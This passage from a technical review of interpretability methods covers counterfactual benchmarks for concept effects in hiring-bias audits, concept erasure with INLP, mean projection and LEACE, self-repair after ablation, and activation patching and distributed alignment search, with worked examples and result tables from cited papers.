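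An audit for discrimination usually needs the narrower effect. An American appeals court asked in 1996 whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and "everything else had been the same". *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) interprets this as keeping the job characteristics at the values they had under the original attribute. The total effect instead measures how the network's decisions would change if the attribute had been different from the start and had shaped the person's education and career.

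The narrower effect can also depend on the values at which the auditor holds the other concepts. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) notes that these values don't matter in a linear system. The example network is linear, so the bonus is 0.05 whatever the values are. A real network might favour men only among applicants with long experience, so the auditor should repeat the test on several kinds of CV.

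The editors of the restaurant reviews changed one concept and held the others fixed, while Toker and colleagues let a change in one concept alter others. The two benchmarks therefore test explanation methods against different effects.

### How the methods did

Toker and colleagues tested the explanation methods on five networks. They trained three small language models (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5) on the generated texts, and gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B only instructions. They scored each method by the average of the three error distances and by order-faithfulness. Order-faithfulness is the share of labels for which a method ranks two changes to the same text in the same order as their true effects, averaged over texts and pairs of changes. If losing a certificate lowers a probability by 0.1 and losing ten years of experience lowers it by 0.3, a method that outputs −1 and −5 gets the order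 right although its numbers are far off. The measure therefore suits methods whose scores have no natural units.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general similarity of sentences | 0.49 | 0.65 |
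| Counterfactuals generated by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

This reverses the order that Gat and colleagues found. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editors well, which helps only when human edits are the reference. Generated counterfactuals may also do worse because they hold other concepts fixed when a change should spread to them. The model that made the edits (Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro) had no access to the equations and couldn't know that a man should get a master's degree. But this can't be the main reason, because matching by concept values also holds the other concepts fixed and did much better. Generated counterfactuals also did worst on the disease texts, where only two of the seven symptoms influence another.

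Ties may explain part of the low order-faithfulness. Guessing the order at random would score about 0.5, but generated counterfactuals scored 0.10 for Llama on the disease texts. Many small edits may have left Llama's output unchanged, with the measure counting a difference of zero as a failure to agree. This seems more likely than the edited texts reversing nearly every ranking.

The best matching method also had an advantage because it measured similarity with a DeBERTa model trained on the same task as the networks under test, and one of those networks was itself a DeBERTa model. The method's error was 0.16 for that network and 0.48 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o on CVs, generated counterfactuals had a lower error (0.43) than any matching method.

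Toker and colleagues tested erasure, which removes a concept from the activations, only on the disease texts and the three trained networks. Its error averaged 0.65 across those networks, compared with 0.59 for generated counterfactuals and 0.29 for the best matching method. Its order-faithfulness averaged 0.46, compared with 0.47 for generated counterfactuals and 0.79 for the best matching method. However, they describe fitting the erasure to activations from the last layer and applying it to the embeddings at the start of the network. An erasure fitted to one layer may not remove the concept at another, so this result is weak evidence against the method.

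The concept attribution method tested was ConceptSHAP, with CAVs as the concept directions. ConceptSHAP assigns each concept a share of the network's accuracy, based on how much its direction adds to various sets of the other directions. It gives only an overall ranking of concepts, and it put 44, 33 and 45 percent of pairs in the right order on the three datasets. Random guessing would get about half right, and the best matching method got 86, 88 and 78 percent. This is evidence against using ConceptSHAP's shares as a measure of effect, but it doesn't test TCAV's scores, which depend on the gradient of the output.

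### Do commercial models ignore race and gender?

Toker and colleagues measure a network's sensitivity to a concept by adding up the absolute changes in the three probabilities and averaging over texts. They report that GPT-4o and Llama are less sensitive to demographic concepts than the trained networks are, and they attribute this to deliberate choices by the developers in later training. On CVs, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 0.21 for gender and 0.36 for age. In the equations, gender changes the applicant's true grade by 0.37 on the same scale, and age changes it by 0.91.

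Other results from the same experiment don't fit this explanation well. In the nurse interviews, GPT-4o's sensitivity to race was 0.72, the highest of any network and above the 0.48 in the equations. On CVs, it responded more to race (0.42) than to certificates (0.23) or volunteering (0.25). Llama's sensitivity in the interviews was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including the nurse's department, so its weak response wasn't specific to demographics. Neither model had trained on the generated texts, so there was no reason to expect either to reproduce the invented rules.

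These are also total effects. In the CV graph, gender affects the applicant's quality only through education, so a network that uses education but not gender will still appear sensitive to gender. Because the effects are absolute values, every accidental change of wording also increases them, and this may account for most of the nearly constant figures for Llama. Changing gender while holding education and experience fixed, and comparing the result with rewrites that change no concept, would show whether either model uses gender itself.

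### Rewrites that change more than the concept

One published pair of CVs was meant to differ only in the applicant's socioeconomic background. The applicant from a low background has "persevered", while the one from a medium background has also led teams and has a proven track record. If a network scores the second CV higher, it may be responding to the leadership rather than to the background. Toker and colleagues had samples of the texts checked by 13 people, who gave the pairs an average of 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility as counterfactuals. But these people could find only 85 percent of the intended concept values in the CVs, compared with 98 percent in the interviews and all of them in the disease posts.

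A language model asked to change one feature of a text may also tidy up the writing. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this in audits of reward models, which are networks that score how good a response is. They added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so someone who simply compared the scores before and after would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

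Their remedy is to rewrite twice. If $y$ is a text with the concept, $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ a rewrite without it and $R$ the score, the estimated effect is

$$R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y, 0)).$$

GPT-4o has now rewritten both texts in the comparison, so neither has typos. The second rewrite of that review also scored −5.6, which gives an effect of zero. Across the whole experiment, this estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimates from the single rewrite and the plain difference between groups moved further from zero. The method works on the same principle as passing both versions of a photograph through the same generator.

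Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect simply adds to the concept's. The pair of CVs would break the first condition, because the leadership appears only in the version with the better background. Researchers can use a separate classifier to check whether the other concepts changed, as with edited images.

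The total effect of race also depends on the graph, which determines which concepts can change and by how much. These equations treat race as a number from 0 to 3 that raises education, and the same network would have a different total effect under a different graph. Toker and colleagues argue that their graphs needn't describe the real world, since they aim to explain the network and not society. That is right for the network's output on any given pair of texts, which doesn't depend on the graph. The texts are also synthetic, so an auditor who wants to know how a network treats real applicants should repeat the comparison on edited versions of real CVs.

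## Removing the concept from the activations

Rewriting a CV can show whether an applicant's gender affects a network's score, but not which activations carry the effect. An analyst can test this by keeping the CV unchanged, erasing gender from the activations at one layer, and running the remaining layers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed this test in *Amnesic Probing*. If the network relies on a concept at that layer, erasing it should make the network worse at its task. The test assumes that a probe can detect the concept and that the analyst can erase it without erasing anything else, as Barez and colleagues point out, but erasing only one concept is very hard.

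### Iterative nullspace projection

Elazar and colleagues erased concepts with *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) had introduced in *Null It Out*. INLP has three steps.

1. Fit a linear probe for the concept, with weight vector $w$.
2. Subtract from each activation vector $a$ the part that lies along $w$:

$$a' = a - \frac{w \cdot a}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

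3. Fit a new probe to the altered activations and repeat, until no new probe does noticeably better than always guessing the majority class.

After the second step, $w \cdot a' = 0$ for every input, so the old probe makes the same prediction for all of them. (The vectors for which $w \cdot a = 0$ form the nullspace of $w$.) For a concept with many classes, the probe has one weight vector per class, and each round removes all of their directions from the activations.

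One round of removal rarely erases a concept completely. In the earlier two-activation example, stripes raise the first activation by 1, the noise in the two activations has a correlation of 0.8, and the best probe has weights (1, −0.8). Removing that direction leaves only variation along (0.8, 1), where the striped and plain averages still differ by 0.62, so a second probe reaches an AUC of 0.63. Removing the second probe's direction erases the remaining information about stripes, but also everything else, because the layer had only two dimensions.

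Any large change to the activations could harm the network, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If this hurts performance as much as removing the concept did, the original drop in performance is not evidence that the network used the concept. The second gives the concept's correct label back as an extra input and retrains the output layer. If performance recovers, losing the label is enough to explain the damage.

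### Six properties of words in BERT

Elazar and colleagues erased six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's last layer, which has 768 activations per word, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before erasure, its accuracy was 94.1 percent on the texts used for three of the properties and 94.0 percent on the texts used for the other three.

| Property | Directions removed | Majority class (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) | With the label given back (%) |
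|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (subject, object, etc.) | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

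Probe accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether a network uses a concept. A probe can detect the end of a phrase far better than guessing, yet erasing this information did not harm word prediction. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered word prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for erasing random directions.

However, BERT's accuracy was so high in this experiment because its input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7 percent. Erasing phrase ends then lowered it to 56.2 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for random directions. Phrase ends therefore matter slightly when BERT has to predict a word from its context. Erasing them reduced accuracy most at layer 6, in the middle of the network.

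When the word was hidden, erasing coarse part of speech reduced BERT's accuracy much more on some words than on others. Accuracy fell from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. We would expect this pattern if BERT had lost information about part of speech, because knowing that a word is a determiner narrows the choice to a handful of words. In one sentence, BERT also replaced "and" with "rotate".

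The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many random ones lowered accuracy almost as much. Giving the label back restored accuracy to only 73.8 percent, so the erasure must have destroyed other information.

Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure. They compared only six properties, so a rank correlation would have to be about 0.89 or more to be statistically significant. The comparison also ignores how accurate a probe would be if it always guessed the most common class. The probe for names has the highest accuracy, 93.5 percent, but always answering "not a name" would score 86.1 percent. If we rank the properties by how far the probe exceeds this baseline, the rank correlation with the damage rises from −0.09 to 0.77. The six properties therefore don't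 show that probe accuracy is uninformative in general, though the case of phrase ends is still an example of a detectable property that is unimportant for a particular output.

### Mean projection and LEACE

INLP removes dozens or hundreds of directions because a probe's weights are a filter, which often differs in direction from the pattern. *Mean projection* instead removes the pattern, which is the difference of means $d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. In the two-activation example, $d$ is (1, 0), so one projection removes the first activation and leaves the second intact. For a concept with several classes, mean projection removes one direction per class. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the relations among other words less. However, a few extreme examples can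 distort the means.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that if all classes have the same average activations, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess under any loss function that is convex in the predictor's output. It also proves the converse. Removing the difference of means is therefore sufficient, because with a convex loss, replacing each example's activations with its class average can't raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the averages are equal, this replacement makes all the examples identical, so the predictor can only make a constant guess.

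Many erasures satisfy this condition, and the paper's method, also called LEACE, is the one that changes the activations least on average. It first rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then projects out the directions that correlate with the concept, then undoes the rescaling. For a concept that is either present or absent, these steps reduce to

$$a' = a - \frac{q \cdot (a - \bar a)}{q \cdot d}\, d, \qquad q = \Sigma_a^{-1} d,$$

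where $\bar a$ is the average activation vector and $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance matrix. LEACE reads the concept with the filter $q$ and subtracts it along the pattern $d$. In the example, it replaces the first activation with the value that the second one predicts, so the noise they share survives. If half of the photographs are striped, the mean squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for setting the first activation to its average.

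The guarantee is limited because equal averages don't prevent a linear score from ranking examples, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. Suppose a score is 0 for every plain photograph, 1 for three quarters of the striped ones, and −3 for the rest. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gives the score no weight. Yet its AUC is 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies 87.5 percent of a balanced set correctly.

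A concept that has been erased overall may also still be detectable within individual classes of the network's task. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may be undetectable across all biographies but still detectable among nurses. *LEACE* gives an example in which a classifier predicts people's professions from BERT's activations. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap between men and women in the share of correct predictions from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 after the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited activations.

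### How much of the damage was collateral

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT tests. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure, with the random-direction control in brackets. Without erasure, accuracy was 94.1 percent.

| Method | Grammatical relation (%) | Fine part of speech (%) | Coarse part of speech (%) |
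|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

INLP, LEACE and mean projection all brought the probes close to the majority-class rate. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 21 points with INLP but only 4 with LEACE, so most of the damage from INLP probably came from removing other information. The remaining effect is more credible because removing an equal number of random directions barely lowered accuracy. Giving the labels back also restored accuracy to nearly 97 percent for all three properties with LEACE and mean projection, but to only 87 percent for grammatical relations with INLP.

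Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP fails the random-direction control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did even more damage. That control probably removed too much. For grammatical relations, it removed 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space, which leaves nothing. INLP's directions overlap, and in a run with hidden words, removing 738 of them lowered the number of independent dimensions by only 425. A fair control would remove as many dimensions as INLP does. The comparison of INLP with the gentler methods doesn't depend on this control, though it covers only three properties, with results from a single run.

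The erasure method also affects where a concept seems to matter most. When *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing on BERT one layer at a time, erasing part of speech did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. INLP removed 360 dimensions at each layer, while LEACE removed 17.

### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) propose two measures for evaluating such interventions. *Completeness* is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target concept, and *selectivity* is how little it changes other concepts. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which they defined with control tasks, is a different measure.) The researchers calculate both using validation probes, which they train separately from the probes used to intervene and on examples where the concepts are uncorrelated.

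For erasure, a validation probe should end up giving each of the concept's $k$ values the same probability. Completeness is

$$1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the probe's probabilities and equal ones, averaged over inputs. If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, $\delta$ is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. For an intervention that switches the concept to another value, completeness is the probability the probe gives to that new value. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in another concept's probabilities, scaled so that the largest possible change gives 0. The harmonic mean of the two, $2cs/(c+s)$, is low if either is low, so an intervention that does nothing can't score well.

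Canby and colleagues tested six interventions on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs in sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target concept was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other concept was the number of the noun next to the verb ("keys"). These are the results at the last layer.

| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Harmonic mean |
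|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (moves activations across a linear probe's boundary) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Three gradient attacks on a nonlinear probe | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (finds a small subspace to erase by optimisation) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient attacks did best at layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep did best at layers 10 and 11, but no method was reliable at every layer. Canby and colleagues conclude that switching a concept's value is a better test than erasing the concept.

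The low completeness of erasure doesn't necessarily mean that the concept survived. If a validation probe assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9 for every sentence, its output contains no information about the subject, but completeness is still 0.2. Canby and colleagues suggest that this might happen because every subject is either singular or plural, so the probe was never trained on activations like the erased ones. Training a new probe on the erased activations would show whether any information remained. The comparison also leaves out mean projection and LEACE, which might have scored higher.

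### Splitting a truth probe into features

Erasing a whole direction doesn't show which parts of it matter. Tiwari and colleagues divided a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction $d_i$ with its strength $f_i$ is a *feature*. Since $a \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, the probe's reading $w \cdot a$ is approximately $\sum_i f_i (w \cdot d_i)$. They ranked features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$ and removed a feature by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activations.

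As described earlier, features that ranked high for both the probe and the gradient of the model's answer flipped far more of the model's true-or-false answers than features that ranked high only for the probe. Further comparisons suggest that the probe is more relevant to the model's answers than that result implies. Each set in the table has 16 features.

| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped (%) | Relative change in the probe's reading |
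|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 | not reported |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's reading | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Features best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradient | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's direction flips almost a fifth of the answers, so the model uses that direction. Ranking features by their alignment with it misses important ones because the ranking ignores how strongly each feature is active. Removing a set chosen by both alignment and activity flipped nearly three times as many answers as removing the best-aligned set, and changed the probe's reading about two and a half times as much. Removing the best-aligned features may therefore have flipped few answers largely because it took away less of what the probe reads.

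The model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. Of those answers, 86 (12 percent) flipped to "False", while 4 of the other 90 (4 percent) flipped to "True". Tiwari and colleagues also take the gap between 86 and 4 as a sign of causal control, but the difference between the rates is much smaller. The main results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

### When erasure changes nothing

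If erasing stripes leaves the zebra logit unchanged, the network may still use them, because linear erasure can miss a concept that later layers read nonlinearly. In the earlier example of two activations that are each 1 or −1, the average is (0, 0) whether or not they match, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged, even if the output depends entirely on whether they match. Linear erasure can also leave information behind in real data. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85 percent.

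The network may also hold a second copy of the concept elsewhere, such as in the activations for another word. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible. Probes on later layers were then only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers could have recovered part of speech from nonlinear traces or from the special marker tokens, whose activations the researchers had not changed.

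Other parts of the network may compensate for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer (a layer that moves information between words) from a language model, another layer made up for it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such *self-repair* in models of many sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected.

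*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The small language model GPT-2 has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name to the output. Its logit exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. The effect of removing both groups together is 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. An analyst who removed only the first three heads would therefore badly underestimate their role.

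Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts already oppose the signal before it is removed, rather than switching on after the damage. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to a logit, and a second neuron, which responds to the first, subtracts 2. Removing the first neuron also stops the second from subtracting, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5, which looks like repair. They varied the strength of the signal in such neurons in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, as expected, and 52 of those opposed it. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 example also fitted this account.

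If a counterweight is responsible for the small change, 3 is the correct total effect of the first neuron, even though its direct contribution is 5. If a backup takes over, the small change hides a real dependence on whatever the two parts have in common. These experiments removed parts of networks, but erasing a concept at one layer could fail to change the output for the same reasons. After erasure, the analyst should fit new probes, including a nonlinear one, to the later layers. If the concept is detectable there, the unchanged output is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

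One remedy is to erase the concept at every layer. *LEACE* does this from the first layer to the last, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier erasures have changed. Erasing part of speech this way raised the prediction error of the language model LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. But the error of Pythia-6.9B rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 it would get by predicting words from their frequency alone. A model that had lost only part of speech should still do better than 2.66, so the erasures probably damaged other information as well.

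### When erasure changes the output

Erasing a concept may lower performance because it also removes a correlated concept. Suppose a classifier predicts profession from the first of two activations and ignores the second, which represents gender. If the two are correlated in the auditing dataset, a gender probe may have weights of (0.6, 0.8). For two people with the same profession value but different genders, projecting out the probe's direction changes the activations from (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) to (−0.16, 0.12) and (0.8, −0.6). The classifier now gives them opposite answers, although it never used gender before.

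Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a concept, so that the classifiers had no reason to learn it, and then erased the concept with INLP. On artificial text, where the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length, accuracy eventually fell to chance, and it fell faster when the task and the concept were more strongly correlated. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers used sentence length. Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In one case, by the time accuracy began to drop, changing the sentence length shifted the classifier's probability by about 25 points, more than before the erasure.

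Neither of Elazar and colleagues' controls reliably detects this error. Removing random directions does less damage because they aren't correlated with the task. Giving the label back can restore performance even if the network never used the concept, since the retrained output layer can use the label to do the task.

LEACE and mean projection reduce unnecessary damage, but if stripes and grassland are correlated, making stripes linearly unpredictable still distorts the information about grassland. The analyst can balance the photographs for grassland before fitting the erasure, then check with a separate probe that grassland is still as detectable as before. Kumar and colleagues also recommend applying the method to a network known not to use the concept. If that network's performance drops, a similar drop in the network under audit is not evidence that it uses the concept.

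## Swapping activations between inputs

Erasure removes a concept from the activations, while *activation patching* replaces the concept's value with one copied from the network's activations on another input. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) compares a version of this method to debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same line, copies a variable from the second run into the first, and lets the first continue. If the first run now produces the second run's output, that variable controls the output.

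### Copying a whole state or a single direction

An analyst testing for stripes needs two inputs that differ only in that concept, such as a photograph of a zebra and a copy with the stripes painted out.

1. Run the network on the striped photograph, the *source*, and store its activations.
2. Run it on the plain photograph, the *base*.
3. Run it on the plain photograph again, but replace some activations at one layer with the stored ones and let the later layers compute as usual.
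4. Compare the zebra logit with the logits from the two ordinary runs.

If the logit is 2 for the plain photograph, 10 for the striped one and 8 after patching, the copied activations restore 75 percent of the difference. Copying from the striped run into the plain one tests whether these activations are enough to raise the logit, while copying from the plain run into the striped one tests whether the striped run's activations are necessary for its higher logit.

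In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each layer has one activation vector per *token*, which stands for a piece of text or a patch of an image. The analyst can copy a whole layer, a whole token, or only one direction within a token's vector. If $a_b$ and $a_s$ are the base and source vectors and $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching along $v$ gives

$$a' = a_b + (v \cdot a_s - v \cdot a_b)\, v.$$

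The base now has the source's value along $v$ and keeps its own values in all perpendicular directions. Patching a subspace does the same for several mutually perpendicular directions at once.

Only patching along the probe's direction tests what the probe reads. Suppose a token has two activations, (2, 1) for the plain photograph and (4, 5) for the striped one. A probe reads stripes from the first activation, but the zebra logit equals the second. Copying the whole token raises the logit from 1 to 5. Copying only the first activation gives (4, 1) and leaves the logit at 1, so an analyst who copied the whole token would be wrong to credit the probe's direction with the effect. Similarly, in Ding and Zhang's language models, copying a whole vector corrected many answers that changes along a single direction did not. Even patching along a probe's weights has a limitation, because the weights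 are a filter and their direction may differ from that of the change the concept causes.

### A vision transformer that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes, which it did with 100 percent accuracy. The network has a token for each image patch and a summary token called CLS. Attention moves information between the tokens in every layer.

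Huang and Chang took an image of two objects, A and B, and a copy without B. Copying B's token from the first image into the empty spot in the second changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying A's token from the first image to the second had this effect, even though A is in both images. By then, A's token must contain information about the rest of the image. They also fitted linear probes for the count, using one randomly chosen token of each kind per image.

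| Token | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Probe reads the count poorly; patching changes the answer | Probe is over 90% accurate; patching changes nothing |
| CLS | Probe is over 90% accurate; patching changes nothing | Probe is over 90% accurate; patching changes the answer |

Part of this pattern follows from the architecture. The final classifier in a standard vision transformer reads only CLS, so copying object tokens after the last layer can't change the answer, whatever they contain. This would be true even of an untrained network. In slightly earlier layers, attention could still carry the count from the object tokens to CLS, so a lack of effect there is evidence about what the network learned. In one test with four objects, copying an object token no longer had an effect by the tenth layer, though two layers of attention remained.

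CLS has a direct path to the output, so the architecture doesn't explain the result for CLS in the middle layers. But the later layers keep adding information from the object tokens, which still reflect the base image, and this may overwrite the copied count. The test shows that the count in CLS is not enough to determine the answer at that stage, though the network may still use it.

The result for object tokens in the middle layers is not a like-for-like comparison, since patching moves the whole vector and the probe detects only linear information in it. The two methods' results may also be compatible. When the source image had three objects and the base image had only one of them, copying that object's token raised the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3. The token therefore seems to contain rough information about the count, which a probe for the exact number would detect poorly. Huang and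 Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one trained network.

### Brackets that must match

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the network needs the type of the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the *top of the stack*. They also probed for *depth*, the number of open brackets, and *distance*, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

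The table shows the change in accuracy on closing brackets that come at least ten positions after their opening bracket, for a base model and four models trained on harder versions of the task.

| Quantity | Probe on the final layer | Intervention | Change in accuracy | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of stack | 100% accurate | Block attention to the matching bracket | −96.7 points | −1.4 |
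| Depth | Correlation 0.67 | Remove the probe's direction | 0 | not reported |
| Distance | Correlation 0.35 | Remove two dimensions the probe uses | 0 | −19.7 |

The contrast is less clear because the interventions differ. Sharma and colleagues also removed the top-of-stack direction from the activations, as they had done for depth, and this had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. The removals came after the network's last attention step, when depth and distance could no longer affect which bracket the network attended to. In another test, they removed eight dimensions aligned with a probe from the vectors that determine attention, and the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78. They conclude that the attention step probably uses this information. The main results therefore show only that depth and distance at the final layer don't affect which bracket the network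 closes. Distance was also barely decodable, since the probe's predictions were worse than always guessing the average ($R^2$ of −0.17).

Activation patching located the step that finds the matching bracket. The researchers changed the type of an opening bracket, so that the network closed it wrongly, then copied in activations at the closing position from the original run. This corrected every answer when the activations came from after the second layer's attention, but none when they came from before it. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the full recovery is guaranteed, because the copied state determines everything the network computes afterwards at that position. The evidence comes from the failure of the earlier copy, which shows that the first layer had not yet fetched the bracket's type. A network from another training run fetched the type in the first layer, so a location found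 in one network may not hold for another trained in the same way.

### Intermediate values that do not reach the answer

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit at position $D$, counting from 0 on the right, is

$$\lfloor N / B^D \rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the quotient is 15.94, which rounds down to 15. Three networks averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on combinations of $N$ and $B$ that they hadn't seen in training.

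Given the formula, a network might compute $B^D$, then the quotient, then the answer. Linear probes seemed to support this. At the token for $D$, they predicted $B^D$ with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and the quotient with 0.96, while a regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 and 0.50. But probes also had substantial predictive accuracy on untrained networks, in some cases nearly as much as on trained ones.

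To find out what the output tokens take from the $D$ token, Darade and Thorat replaced only the information that the output tokens receive from it through attention. They took the replacement from a second prompt that differed in one of the three inputs. If this information includes the quotient, changing $N$ from 255 to 100 in the second prompt should change the answer to the first from 15 to 6, because 100/16 is 6.25.

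| Input that differs | Answers that stayed the same | Answers that matched the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The route therefore carries the digit position, and the quotient that the probe decodes there has no detectable effect on the answer. Changing $D$ alone also changes the quotient, so that result can't show which of the two affects the answer, but it confirms that the patch works. The patch replaced everything the output tokens received from the $D$ token, including the component along the probe's direction. Because the experiment measured only final answers, it would miss a small effect on the logits.

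Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of connections between tokens that could do the task. Keeping 28 percent of the connections preserved 93.4 percent accuracy, and in these reduced networks $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output tokens mostly by separate routes. The network may still compute the quotient at the output tokens. They did not work out that last step, and they limit their claim to the routes they tested.

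### Learning which subspace to swap

Patching along a probe's direction may have no effect because the probe found the wrong direction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed *distributed alignment search* (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS chooses which subspace to swap based on the effect the swap has on the network's output.

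They illustrate the need for it with a small network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are 1. Its two activations are $0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it answers "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's value of $x_1$ with the source's should change the answer to "true". Copying only the first activation gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The network represents $x_1$ in a combination of both activations, along the direction (0.94, 0.34). Patching along that direction gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the answer becomes "true".

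To use DAS, the analyst writes down an algorithm the network might follow, with a named intermediate value. For many pairs of inputs, the method rotates the base and source activations, swaps a fixed number of the rotated coordinates, rotates back and runs the later layers. It then compares the network's output with what the algorithm would output if its intermediate value were swapped. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to improve the match, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

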